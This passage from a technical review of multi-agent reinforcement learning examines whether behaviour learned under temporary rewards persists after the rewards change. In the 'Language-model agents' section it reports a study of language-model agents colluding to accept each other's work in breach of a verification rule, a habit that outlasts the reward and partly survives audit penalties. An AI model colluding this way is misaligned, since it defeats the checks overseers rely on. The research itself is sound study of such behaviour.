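Switching the rewards also makes stored experience out of date. Many algorithms learn repeatedly from a replay buffer of past actions and rewards, and after a switch the rewards in the buffer are wrong. Freitag and colleagues store the two parts of the reward separately so that they can recompute the total for old experiences. They report that reusing this data is critical for stability. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found a smaller benefit in a racing game. In training runs with five reward functions, data collected under the previous reward function helped early on, but the final behaviour was similar without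 it.

With several learners, recomputing rewards fixes only part of the problem, because the buffer also records what the other agents did in the first phase. In the worked game, the column agent's corrected data would show the row agent playing A almost every time, so the column agent would learn to play B. That is right until the row agent changes its behaviour, after which the old data would mislead the column agent.

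Finally, a network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. *Stagnant Neuron* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two agents on five payoff matrices in turn and then on the first again. The agents used QMIX, a method for teams with a shared reward, in which a "mixing network" combines the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team. When the agents returned to the first matrix, their value estimates stayed less accurate than the first time, despite the same amount of training. Networks that started from random weights did better.

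Liu and colleagues trace the problem to neurons whose updates have become tiny relative to their weights, most of them in the mixing network. When they suppressed the updates of more neurons, the errors grew, which suggests that these neurons help cause the problem. The evidence is less clear for dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, leaves open whether they cause the loss of plasticity or merely accompany it. *PRIME* (2026) cites a multi-agent study in which dormant neurons were also concentrated in QMIX's mixing network and became more common as teams grew.

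These experiments are harsher than a burn-in, which changes the rewards only once. Independent learners also have no mixing network. A designer could use QMIX in the first phase, when all agents receive the same reward, but would have to replace it at the switch if the agents' original rewards differ. A more relevant danger may be that agents can overfit to the patterns of coordination they learn early, which *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) lists among the problems specific to multi-agent learning. A burn-in is meant to teach such patterns, and they help or hinder depending on how well they suit the original game.

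## Does behaviour learned under temporary incentives survive their removal?

Several experiments have given learning agents extra incentives and later withdrawn them. None used a potential as the first-phase reward, but they come closer to testing a burn-in than Lakheshar and Rezagholi's simulations do. In the simplest experiment, agents reliably kept their learned behaviour only in the game where it was a strict equilibrium under the original rewards.

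### Switching off a planner

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) studied pairs of learners that can each cooperate or defect. A third learner, the planning agent, observes their actions and gives each an extra reward or punishment of up to 3 points. It aims to raise the total of the two learners' original rewards.

The planner can't use ordinary reinforcement learning easily, because its payments don't count towards that total. They affect it only by changing how the learners update. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead. Let $V$ be the expected total of the original rewards, $V_i^p$ the expected extra reward of agent $i$, $\theta_i$ the parameter that sets the agent's probability of cooperating, and $\eta$ its step size. To a first approximation, the planner adjusts its payments to increase

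$$\eta \sum_i \frac{\partial V_i^p}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i},$$

which is large when the payments push each agent in the direction that benefits the pair.

The learners began by cooperating a quarter of the time. They trained for 4,000 episodes with the planner and then for 4,000 more without it. The results below are means over ten runs:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
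|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward when both cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reward for cooperating alone** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Reward for defecting alone** | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| **Reward when both defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mutual cooperation, never a planner** | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| **Mutual cooperation, planner on** | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| **Mutual cooperation, planner withdrawn** | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
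| **Total reward, never a planner** | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| **Total reward, planner withdrawn** | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |

In this Stag Hunt, an agent does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates more than half the time. Agents that start out cooperating a quarter of the time therefore end up both defecting. The planner only has to raise their cooperation rate above one half, and the original rewards then keep them cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent always gains 1 point by defecting, so cooperation collapses once the planner is gone. In Chicken, an agent gains half a point by defecting against a cooperator, and the strict equilibria are the two outcomes in which one agent cooperates and the other defects.

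The 53.8% for Chicken was probably measured while the agents were still changing. Its standard deviation is 29.4 percentage points. The reported total reward implies that both agents defected at the same time only about 1% of the time, compared with 11% at the equilibrium in which both randomise. Most likely, one agent in each pair was still cooperating almost always while the other was moving towards defection. If so, longer training would have lowered the figure further. Some agents had not finished unlearning cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma either. The total reward there is 2 plus twice the sum of the two agents' cooperation probabilities. The reported rewards therefore imply that this sum averaged 0.30 after the planner was withdrawn, compared with 0.01 in runs that never had one.

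Keeping the incentives in place may require less intervention than one would expect. Once cooperation was common, the planner learned to stop rewarding it and to punish defection instead. Since the agents rarely defected, the amounts it handed out fell towards zero. The learners can also provide incentives themselves. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves that two agents that learn to reward each other converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but these incentives stay available throughout.

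The planner was less reliable in a game with many steps. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) tested it on two agents that collect coloured coins on a small grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. In five runs of 250,000 episodes, the agents cooperated somewhat more than they would have by grabbing every coin, but the amount varied widely and no run reached full cooperation. Baumann did not test removing the incentives in this game.

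### All three games already have a potential

The switch-off test provides little evidence about cycling. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt are all exact potential games, because in any symmetric game with two agents and two actions, the gains from switching actions cancel in pairs around the loop of joint actions. The learners would therefore have settled without the planner's help. The planner changed where they settled, so this is a test of equilibrium selection.

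Potentialization would not have had the same effect. In this Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, it produces a shared reward with exactly the incentives the agents already had. In Chicken, it only raises the gain from defecting against a cooperator from 0.5 to 1. Agents that started out cooperating a quarter of the time would still have ended up defecting together in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and in Chicken one would have cooperated while the other defected. The success in Stag Hunt is therefore evidence that a temporary reward can lead agents to a better equilibrium, but not that Lakheshar and Rezagholi's rewards would.

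### Choosing among many altered rewards

A designer who does not know which altered rewards lead to a good equilibrium can try many of them. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient (RPG). RPG draws a set of reward functions at random and trains a separate pair of agents on each. It then evaluates every pair under the original rewards, picks the best pair, and trains it further on those rewards. The agents learn by policy gradient, which means each one adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward.

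Tang and colleagues prove two theorems about Stag Hunt. Suppose each agent gets $a$ if both hunt the stag, $d$ if both hunt hares, $c$ if it hunts the stag alone, and $b$ if it hunts hares while its partner hunts the stag. Let $a-b = \varepsilon(d-c)$, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. When $\varepsilon$ is small, an agent loses much more by hunting the stag alone than it gains by joining a partner who hunts it.

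An agent becomes more likely to hunt the stag only while its partner hunts it with a probability above $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If both agents start below this threshold, they both move towards hares. With starting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that policy gradient finds the stag equilibrium is therefore at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+\varepsilon)^2} = \frac{2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1+2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}.$$

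For $a=4$, $b=3$, $c=-5$ and $d=1$, one of the games they tested, $\varepsilon$ is 1/6 and the bound is 27%. The true chance is much lower. With very small learning steps, the agents reach the stag only when the average of their two starting probabilities is above the threshold, which has probability $2\varepsilon^2/(1+\varepsilon)^2$, or about 4%.

By the second theorem, if RPG draws all four altered rewards uniformly between −1 and 1 in each of $N$ runs, the chance that at least one run ends at the stag equilibrium is $1-0.6^N$ or more. This bound no longer depends on $\varepsilon$, because the original rewards play no part in the first phase.

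The theorem slightly overstates the chance of success. Its proof counts a run as a success if both agents start by moving towards the stag, but in the random games that resemble Chicken, the agents later separate and end on different actions. For very small steps, the exact chance of success in one run is 3/8, because a quarter of the random games make the stag the better choice whatever the partner does, and another quarter are coordination games in which the agents reach it half the time. The theorem should therefore read $1-0.625^N$, which makes little practical difference.

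These numbers make it possible to separate the effect of changing the rewards from that of choosing among runs. For the game with $c=-5$, the chances of ending at the stag equilibrium are:

| | One run | Best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Original rewards throughout** | 4% | 34% |
| **Random first-phase rewards, then the original ones** | 37.5% | 99% |

A single burn-in on random rewards helps about as much as ten attempts on the original rewards. RPG's near-certain success requires both random rewards and multiple attempts. A single random burn-in can also do harm. In a Stag Hunt where agents trained directly on the original rewards almost always learn to hunt the stag, it leaves both agents hunting hares 37.5% of the time.

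A first phase that gives both agents the sum of their rewards would do better here than a random one. By the same calculation, it leads both agents to hunt the stag 84% of the time. If the penalty for hunting the stag alone is 100 instead of 5, the figure falls to 53%, because one agent's loss now greatly lowers the shared reward too.

### What RPG found in larger games

Tang and colleagues also tested RPG on games with many steps, using neural networks and three random seeds per experiment. In Monster-Hunt, two agents move on a five-by-five grid with two apples and a monster that chases the nearest agent. An apple is worth 2 points. An agent that meets the monster alone loses 2, but if the agents catch it together, each gets 5. RPG keeps these three events and randomises their values between −5 and 5.

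RPG consistently found a strategy with a higher payoff than any of six alternatives did, including policy gradient with shared rewards, several exploration methods, and population-based training. The population-based method trained as many pairs in parallel as RPG, but on the original rewards. That comparison is the most relevant to a burn-in because it suggests that choosing among many runs is not enough without altered rewards. Sharing rewards wasn't enough either, plausibly because agents are still penalised for meeting the monster alone and can still safely collect apples instead of learning a difficult joint hunt.

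No single set of altered rewards was always best. One useful set made apples worthless and gave an agent 2 points for meeting the monster alone. Agents trained on it often learned to meet in a corner and wait for the monster, but occasionally learned the better strategy of meeting and then moving towards the monster together. After fine-tuning on the original rewards, RPG always reached the better strategy. In a second grid game, agents earn points by stepping together on a moving light. An agent that steps on it alone loses points, and the penalty grows the longer they have cooperated. Removing this penalty produced the optimal strategy without fine-tuning.

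The results from a simplified version of the online game Agar.io are closer to a burn-in because they show the same agents before and after fine-tuning. Two agents hunt small scripted cells, which they can catch more easily by working together, but the larger agent can eat its partner. In the standard version, but not the aggressive one, an agent loses points when it loses mass.

| | Population-based training | Best first-phase agents | The same agents after fine-tuning |
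|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard: reward** | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| **Standard: joint hunts per episode** | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| **Aggressive: reward** | 3.3 | 6.0 | 8.9 |
| **Aggressive: joint hunts per episode** | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

In the standard version, the best first-phase agents had trained on a fully shared reward. When they returned to individual rewards, they kept most of their cooperation and hunted alone more often, which raised their average reward. This is the closest these experiments come to Lakheshar and Rezagholi's idea of learning the common interest first. However, the advantage over population-based training is only 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3, and the shared reward was the best option found by a search.

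In the aggressive version, the best first-phase rewards were individual rewards with no bonus for eating the partner. Fine-tuning restored the bonus, and the agents then also learned to let each other eat part of their mass, which carries no penalty for the giver in this version. Much of the final reward therefore came from new learning after the switch.

The learning algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, and updates the agents' behaviour by comparing actual rewards with these estimates. After the first phase, the estimates are still based on that phase's rewards. Tang and colleagues therefore retrain the critic on the original rewards while holding the agents' behaviour fixed, and only then fine-tune the behaviour. They report that this makes the second phase significantly more stable.

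They did not report how an average pair of agents would do after one randomly chosen first phase and fine-tuning. That comparison would separate the effect of the burn-in from that of the search, and a designer who can do only one training run needs that result.

### A subsidy that ends and a tax that stays

Another experiment, which removed an incentive halfway through a run, seems at first to contradict the result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) models data sharing between a citizen and a large data owner as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. A regulator gives both agents a bonus for mutual cooperation during the first 500 of 1,000 rounds. It can also tax each agent's reward at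 up to 50% and split the revenue equally between them. The paper version, *Data sharing games* (2021), reports the same experiment.

With the tax, the agents continued to cooperate after the bonus ended. They failed to cooperate without the tax, even when bonuses were high. Gallego Alcalá concludes that taxes and bonuses reinforce each other.

The tax explains why cooperation persisted, since it remained in force for all 1,000 rounds. At a tax rate $x$ on both agents, a lone defector keeps $6-3x$ and the lone cooperator receives $3x$. If $x$ is above one third, the defector gets less than the 5 it would earn by cooperating, and the cooperator gets more than the 1 it would earn by defecting. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other agent does. The agents in this experiment have no memory of earlier rounds, so they can't sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. If the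 regulator kept the tax above one third, the agents were still following their incentives when they cooperated after the bonus ended.

The runs without a tax don't test persistence, because the agents never learned to cooperate. A bonus $I$ turns the game into a Stag Hunt only if it exceeds 1, and even then an agent gains by cooperating only if its partner cooperates with probability above $1/I$. Agents that start by cooperating half the time would need a bonus of more than 2. Taxes alone weren't sufficient either, with the average reward settling near 3, far below the 5 available from mutual cooperation.

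### Payments that fade but never stop

A designer could also reduce the incentives gradually without ever removing them entirely. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies when a mediator can bring learners to a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round goes to zero.

The mediator knows the game, but all it knows about how the agents learn is a bound $R(T)$ on each agent's cumulative regret after $T$ rounds. This regret is how much more the agent would have earned in total with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The bound must grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round vanishes. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

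A simple scheme for normal-form games shows why steering is possible. The target $a^*$ is an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. The mediator promises payments that make each agent's target action better for it than any other action by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do. When everyone plays $a^*$, a payment of $\alpha$ each is enough, because $a^*$ is already an equilibrium. The mediator owes more, up to $M$ per agent, only when someone deviates.

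Each deviation costs an agent at least $\alpha$ compared with always playing its target action. If the regret bound also holds with the payments included, the agent can deviate at most $R(T)/\alpha$ times. With $n$ agents, the average payment per round is then at most

$$n\alpha + \frac{n^2 M R(T)}{\alpha T}.$$

If $R(T)$ grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the mediator can set $\alpha = T^{-1/4}$. Both terms then shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, and so does the share of rounds in which anyone deviates.

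The total payment still grows without limit, and *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* states that no mediator can solve the general problem with a bounded total. In Stag Hunt, for example, two agents that always hunt hares have no regret under the original rewards. If a mediator spends at most $B$ on encouraging them to hunt the stag and they ignore it, their regret is at most about $B$. A regret bound that grows without limit will eventually exceed that amount, so the mediator can't rule out agents that behave this way.

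A burn-in changes the rewards for a limited time, so the total change is bounded and success can't be guaranteed for all low-regret learners. It worked in Baumann and colleagues' Stag Hunt because their learners move steadily toward higher reward. A designer who relies on a burn-in has to know something about the learning rule, which is usually a reasonable requirement when the designer also built the agents.

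A mediator can phase out its added rewards only if the target behaviour is an equilibrium of the original game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting against a cooperator gains a player 1 extra point, a mediator that can only add rewards would have to give each cooperator at least 1 point in every round of mutual cooperation. Threatening punishment takes fewer points, as the planner's results showed, but the threat must remain credible.

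### When an equilibrium is not enough

Even if cooperation is an equilibrium of the original game, neural networks may stop cooperating during further training. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) continued training agents that already cooperated. In some runs they multiplied all rewards by a constant between 0.25 and 4, which does not change the game's equilibria.

One of their environments is a repeated game in which two agents specialise in different goods and trade them. Cooperation is profitable there, and an agent can sustain it by threatening to stop trading for good. Many systems let the critic share layers with the network that chooses actions, so errors in estimating rewards can alter the features on which behaviour depends. Hao and colleagues compared this standard design with one that blocks the critic's updates to the shared layers and another that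 has no critic. They recorded a loss of cooperation when agents failed five evaluations in a row:

| | Rewards unchanged | Rewards multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic updates the shared layers** | 30 of 60 runs | 60 of 60 runs |
| **Critic present, updates blocked** | 2 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
| **No critic** | 0 of 60 runs | 0 of 60 runs |

The second environment is a small version of a game in which agents must clean a river to keep apples growing. With plain gradient steps, cooperation broke down only when the critic could update the shared layers and rewards were multiplied by four, and then in 11 of 20 runs. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step, cooperation broke down in every design with rewards multiplied by four, including the design without a critic. In the trading game, the failures in the table occurred with Adam, and none occurred with plain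 gradient steps.

This matters for a burn-in because the first-phase rewards may have a very different scale from the original ones, particularly with potentialization, which can add up gains along a long path of improvements. A designer who restores the original rewards might then see cooperation disappear and wrongly blame the game's incentives rather than the training setup. Keeping the two sets of rewards on a similar scale is an easy precaution, although half of the runs with shared layers failed in the trading game even without rescaling.

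### Language-model agents

The newest evidence comes from agents that don't update their weights. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies pairs of language-model agents that check each other's work on Python functions. A rule allows an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log of every test. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents can only send each other messages of up to 200 characters, so they can follow the rule only by rejecting the work. They earn 10 points for each verdict that correctly describes the work. Since the work is usually good, this gives them an incentive to break the rule and accept it.

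Cahyono calls an episode collusive if both agents accept. He saved the history of each pair once it had colluded twice, then continued from that same history under different conditions. He used 15 histories for each of three models and continued most of them for four or five episodes. The table gives the share of collusive episodes:

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
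| **Reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops, agents not told** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops, agents told** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **10-point penalty, unexplained** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **10-point penalty with audit message** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **Reward stops, memories wiped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents that had never received the reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the behaviour, but the agents' record of past episodes was enough to continue it. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, agents that could remember only their most recent episodes stopped colluding once the rewarded episodes were no longer in memory.

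Equilibrium selection doesn't explain this persistence very well. After the reward stops, accepting and rejecting both earn no reward, so any behaviour is an equilibrium and the agents have no reward-based reason to change. The unexplained penalty comes closer to a real counter-incentive, but at 10 points it may do little more than cancel the usual reward for accepting. The agents also have only a few episodes to learn from it.

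Replacing one agent tests whether a habit belongs to the individual or to the pair. When the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted its new partner's work in 73%, 99% and 56% of cases for the three models, in the order of the table. The new partners always rejected the remaining agent's work, so the pairs no longer colluded. When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. For GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, it returned within five episodes more often than it arose between two fresh agents in the same time.

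These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is in general, because Cahyono selected pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. His agents also keep a full transcript of their interaction. If such agents went through a burn-in, clearing the transcript afterwards would probably erase what they had learned, unless training had also changed their weights.

### Benefit or distortion

Whether a lasting change is good depends on how the designer judges the final behaviour. In Stag Hunt, the temporary planner roughly tripled the agents' total reward under the original rules, and neither agent would gain by changing its behaviour alone. That result is hard to object to if the rewards capture everything the designer cares about.

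The judgement is harder when equilibria favour different agents. RPG selects its best run with an evaluation function such as

$$\beta U_1 + (1-\beta) U_2,$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the agents' expected original rewards and $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues could ignore the choice of $\beta$ because the equilibria they found gave both agents the same reward. In Chicken, the choice of $\beta$ decides which agent gets 3.5 and which gets 2. A burn-in makes the same decision without stating it, through the first-phase rewards and the agents' starting behaviour.

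Higher rewards for the agents can also harm others. Cahyono cites earlier work in which pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. A burn-in that helped such agents coordinate would raise their rewards and harm their customers, and the harm would be greater if the coordination outlasted the burn-in.

Behaviour can also persist because the agents have not yet adapted. This would be a distortion even if it looked cooperative, since the agents would not be optimising the restored rewards. In Chicken, for example, a designer who evaluated the agents after 4,000 episodes could easily mistake slow unlearning for a stable compromise. The designer can check by training for longer after the switch and by measuring how much each agent could still gain if it alone changed its behaviour. If an agent could still gain a lot, its behaviour is unlikely to last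 under continued training.

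## Do staged rewards make multi-agent training faster?

Lakheshar and Rezagholi recommend a burn-in because they expect it to save time. Designers have staged rewards for years for similar reasons, and in some games agents barely learn without staging. But most of these schedules address how often agents receive rewards, which is a different problem from cycling. The experiments also rarely measure speed well enough to show whether staging makes training faster.

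### From frequent rewards to rare ones

A reward is sparse if agents seldom receive it, for example only when they win. Agents that start by acting at random may never win, so they have nothing to learn from. To fix this, researchers usually start with dense rewards, which agents earn often for smaller achievements, and withdraw them later.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, did this in Lux, a strategy game in which two teams gather fuel and build cities. A team can grow to 1,000 units on the largest maps, and the team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins. In phase 1, a team earns rewards for new workers, city tiles, research and fuel. In phase 2, it gets a reward only at the end, equal to the square root of the difference in city tiles, with a minus sign if it lost. In phase 3, it gets 1 for a win and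 −1 for a loss. Chen and colleagues tested five schedules on small maps, against the program that had won a public Lux competition:

| Training schedule | Win rate |
|---|---|
| **Phase 3 only** | about 0% |
| **Phase 1 only** | about 50% |
| **Phases 1 and 3** | about 70% |
| **Phases 1 and 2** | 85% |
| **All three phases** | above 90% |

The agents here learned only with dense rewards, so the benefit went beyond speed. Without phase 2, they improved more slowly and still did worse after longer training, perhaps because the margin distinguishes a narrow defeat from a heavy one. But a strategy can win most of its games and still score badly in phase 2. One that wins by one tile 60% of the time and loses by 25 tiles otherwise gets an average reward of −1.4 in phase 2 and +0.2 in phase 3. That may be why the last phase still helped.

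The phases differed in discounting as well as in rewards. In phase 1, agents discounted future rewards by 1% per turn, so a reward 100 turns away counted for 37% of its value. In the later phases they did not discount. Chen and colleagues don't report error bars for the win rates or the number of training runs. The experiment's main limitation as evidence about burn-ins is that a single neural network controls every unit on a team and learns by playing against itself. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether staging helps several independent learners settle.

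Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, tied the schedule to the agents' progress. Pommerman is a two-against-two game in which players blast through walls with bombs and try to eliminate their opponents. At each step $t$, an agent receives

$$r_t = \alpha\, e_t + (1-\alpha)\,R, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \tanh(1.2\,x),$$

where $e_t$ is a dense reward for exploring, $R$ is the reward for winning or losing, and $x$ is the average number of opponents eliminated per game. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 if the agents eliminate nobody, 0.17 if they eliminate one opponent on average, and 0.02 if they eliminate both.

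The agents first faced opponents that stood still, then ones that moved, and finally ones that also placed bombs. They advanced when they won 55% of their games. One set of agents had an adaptive schedule, which adjusted $\alpha$ according to their results, and another had a schedule that reduced $\alpha$ steadily regardless of results. Both sets passed the first stage after about 5 million steps, so the adaptive schedule saved no time there. When the opponents began to move, performance dropped. The adaptive schedule then raised the exploration reward again, and those agents recovered. The agents on the steady schedule never passed the second stage, although Huynh and colleagues say that tuning it could have improved the result.

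A burn-in with one irreversible switch is more like the steady schedule than the adaptive one. The experiment can't show how much time the exploration reward saved, because it compares two ways of withdrawing that reward.

A recent example comes from Overcooked, in which two agents cook and deliver dishes together. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 30 million steps to create partners for the benchmark in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. Helper rewards faded linearly to zero over the first 15 million steps, leaving only the shared reward of 20 points for a correct delivery and −20 for a wrong one. This common-interest game has no competitive part to return to. They wanted competent partners and kept only agents that scored above a threshold, so their setup illustrates current practice but isn't evidence that fading saves time.

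Its learning-rate schedule matters for any burn-in. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises during the first 5% of training and then falls along a cosine curve. If it falls to zero, agents that switched from the helper rewards halfway through training would have only about a fifth of the total learning rate, summed over all updates, left for the original rewards.

### Team spirit runs the other way

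OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, used a schedule that changed how far agents share rewards. Each team has five players, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each hero a mixture of its own reward $r_i$ and the team's average reward $\bar r$:

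$$r_i' = (1-\tau)\,r_i + \tau\,\bar r.$$

They called $\tau$ "team spirit" and raised it during training, so the heroes learned mainly from their own rewards at first and later from the team's.

With two agents, if $S$ is the half-sum of their rewards and $D$ is the first agent's half-difference, this formula gives them $S + (1-\tau)D$ and $S - (1-\tau)D$. Raising $\tau$ shrinks the competitive part until only the common interest remains at $\tau = 1$. Training that starts from the common interest would instead lower $\tau$ from 1 to 0.

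Partial sharing is often not enough to stop a cycle. For every $\tau$ below 1, matching pennies is still the same game with smaller payoffs. In the earlier mixture of matching pennies with a bonus of 0.5, the cycle disappears once $\tau$ exceeds 3/4.

Starting with individual rewards makes it easier for a hero to learn which rewards came from its own actions, a problem known as credit assignment. This is harder when the hero receives the team's average. Suppose an action affects only the hero's own reward, and the five rewards vary independently by the same amount. Averaging divides the effect of the action by 5 but the random variation only by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, so the hero needs five times as much experience to detect the effect equally well. Lakheshar and Rezagholi's simulations leave out this disadvantage of giving all agents the same reward, because the replicator equation uses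 expected rewards, which have no such noise.

OpenAI Five's victory doesn't establish that its schedule was good. The system was trained in a single ten-month run, and Berner and colleagues say they set many details without fully testing the alternatives.

*Megaverse* (2021) provides a more controlled comparison, with three runs per setting. Teams of two or four agents learned eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, with and without a team spirit that rose from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. Sharing rewards in this way improved the results of both team sizes in one task, building towers from boxes, and had no effect or did harm in the other seven. In the tower task, agents with individual rewards competed to place the boxes, and four of them did worse than one alone.

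This fits the idea that sharing rewards helps when individual rewards set agents against each other and hurts when they don't. In two of the other tasks, exploring a maze and collecting objects, agents could score well while ignoring each other, and team spirit lowered their scores. But *Megaverse* tests only the individual-to-shared order, so its results don't show which order is better.

Starting with individual rewards isn't always necessary. *s$^3$* (2026) trains teams of language-model agents on a shared reward from the beginning. Eight teams attempt the same problem, and every member of team $g$ learns from

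$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon},$$

where $R_g$ is the team's reward, $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation over the eight teams, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This reinforces behaviour that distinguishes successful teams from failed ones, without estimating what each member contributed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also trains every agent on one collective signal. It cites earlier work in which agents that shared network parameters and learned from the team reward alone matched more elaborate methods on StarCraft tasks. In these systems, the agents have a common goal throughout, so the question of returning to individual rewards never comes up.

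Ghiya and Sycara (2020), in *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, come closer to starting with a common-interest game. Two or three agents guard a target by hiding which of several landmarks it is, while an adversary tries to guess it from their movements. Agents trained on the deception reward alone learned no reasonable behaviour, so Ghiya and Sycara first rewarded them for covering all the landmarks and then gradually added the deception reward.

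With two agents, raising the weight on deception from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the adversary's average count of correct target choices from 19.8 to 11.6, but the agents also covered the landmarks less well. At a weight of 0.5, they again failed to learn anything reasonable, so the first-phase reward had more than half of the weight in every successful run. The adversary was a fixed script that moved towards the landmark with the closest agent. The learning agents shared one reward in both phases, so the schedule introduced competition with the script but not among the learners.

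The Agar.io experiment with reward randomization moved from shared to individual rewards, but only after a search had picked the best first phase. A direct test would train the same agents with the two kinds of reward in both orders, and also with $\tau$ held constant.

### Shaping that keeps the equilibria

Potential-based reward shaping adds rewards that a designer never has to remove. Its potential is a function of the environment's state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and not of the joint action. Call it $\Psi(s)$. When the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

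$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Psi(s') - \Psi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later. Added up over time, these extra rewards cancel almost completely:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Psi(s_{t+1}) - \Psi(s_t)\big] = -\Psi(s_0).$$

For each later state, the same amount is added once and subtracted once, so the total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, which the agents can't influence. If episodes end, the designer also has to set the potential to zero at the end, or a term for the final state remains. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) uses this to prove that shaping the rewards of any number of agents in this way leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged.

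The extra rewards can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. In one example, the first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. A helpful $\Psi$ is 5 at the start, 10 on the risky route, 15 after successful coordination and 0 everywhere else. With no discounting, the extra rewards are 5, 5 and −15 if the agents coordinate on the risky route; 5, −10 and 0 if they fail to coordinate; and −5, 0 and 0 on the safe route. Each sequence adds up to −5, but the early rewards affect which actions the agents try.

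Over 100 runs, the agents settled on the best outcome 72% of the time without shaping and 100% of the time with this potential. With a potential that favoured failed coordination, they never settled on the best outcome and took the safe route instead, which is also an equilibrium. They settled on it after about 10,000 episodes, compared with about 29,000 for unshaped agents to settle. The bad potential made learning faster but the result worse, so convergence time alone is not enough to judge a burn-in. When Devlin and Kudenko used ordinary bonuses that did not cancel, the agents learned to fail at coordination, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

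Shaping can't create a potential game for the same reason that it preserves equilibria. If an agent gains 2 by changing its policy in the original game, it gains exactly 2 with shaping. Any improvement cycle therefore remains, with the same gains at each step. In the simplest case, repeated matching pennies, there is only one state, so shaping adds the constant $-(1-\gamma)\Psi(s)$ to every reward, which has no effect on the replicator equation.

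A Q-learner might explore differently at first, because its rewards have shifted relative to its initial estimates. This fits Devlin and Kudenko's result that shaping affects a Q-learner's choices in the same way as adding $\Psi(s)$ to its initial estimates for every action in state $s$. Shaping helps agents learn to navigate an environment early in training, but it doesn't help resolve conflicts between their incentives.

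### Keeping the helper rewards separate

Shaping requires helper rewards of a particular form. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) allows any form by giving each agent one policy for the true reward, one for each helper reward, and a controller that decides which policy to follow at each step. The controller learns only from the true reward, so it can stop using a helper policy that leads to bad results. All the policies learn from the same experience, whichever one produced it.

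This was tested on a small StarCraft battle with three soldiers on each side. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the helper reward counted only the damage the agents dealt. Agents that learned from the helper reward, alone or added to the true one, won about half of their battles, because the helper reward gave them no reason to protect themselves. Agents that learned from the true reward alone received it too rarely to find a good policy. The method with separate policies won nearly every battle, as did an earlier method that also trains two policies per agent.

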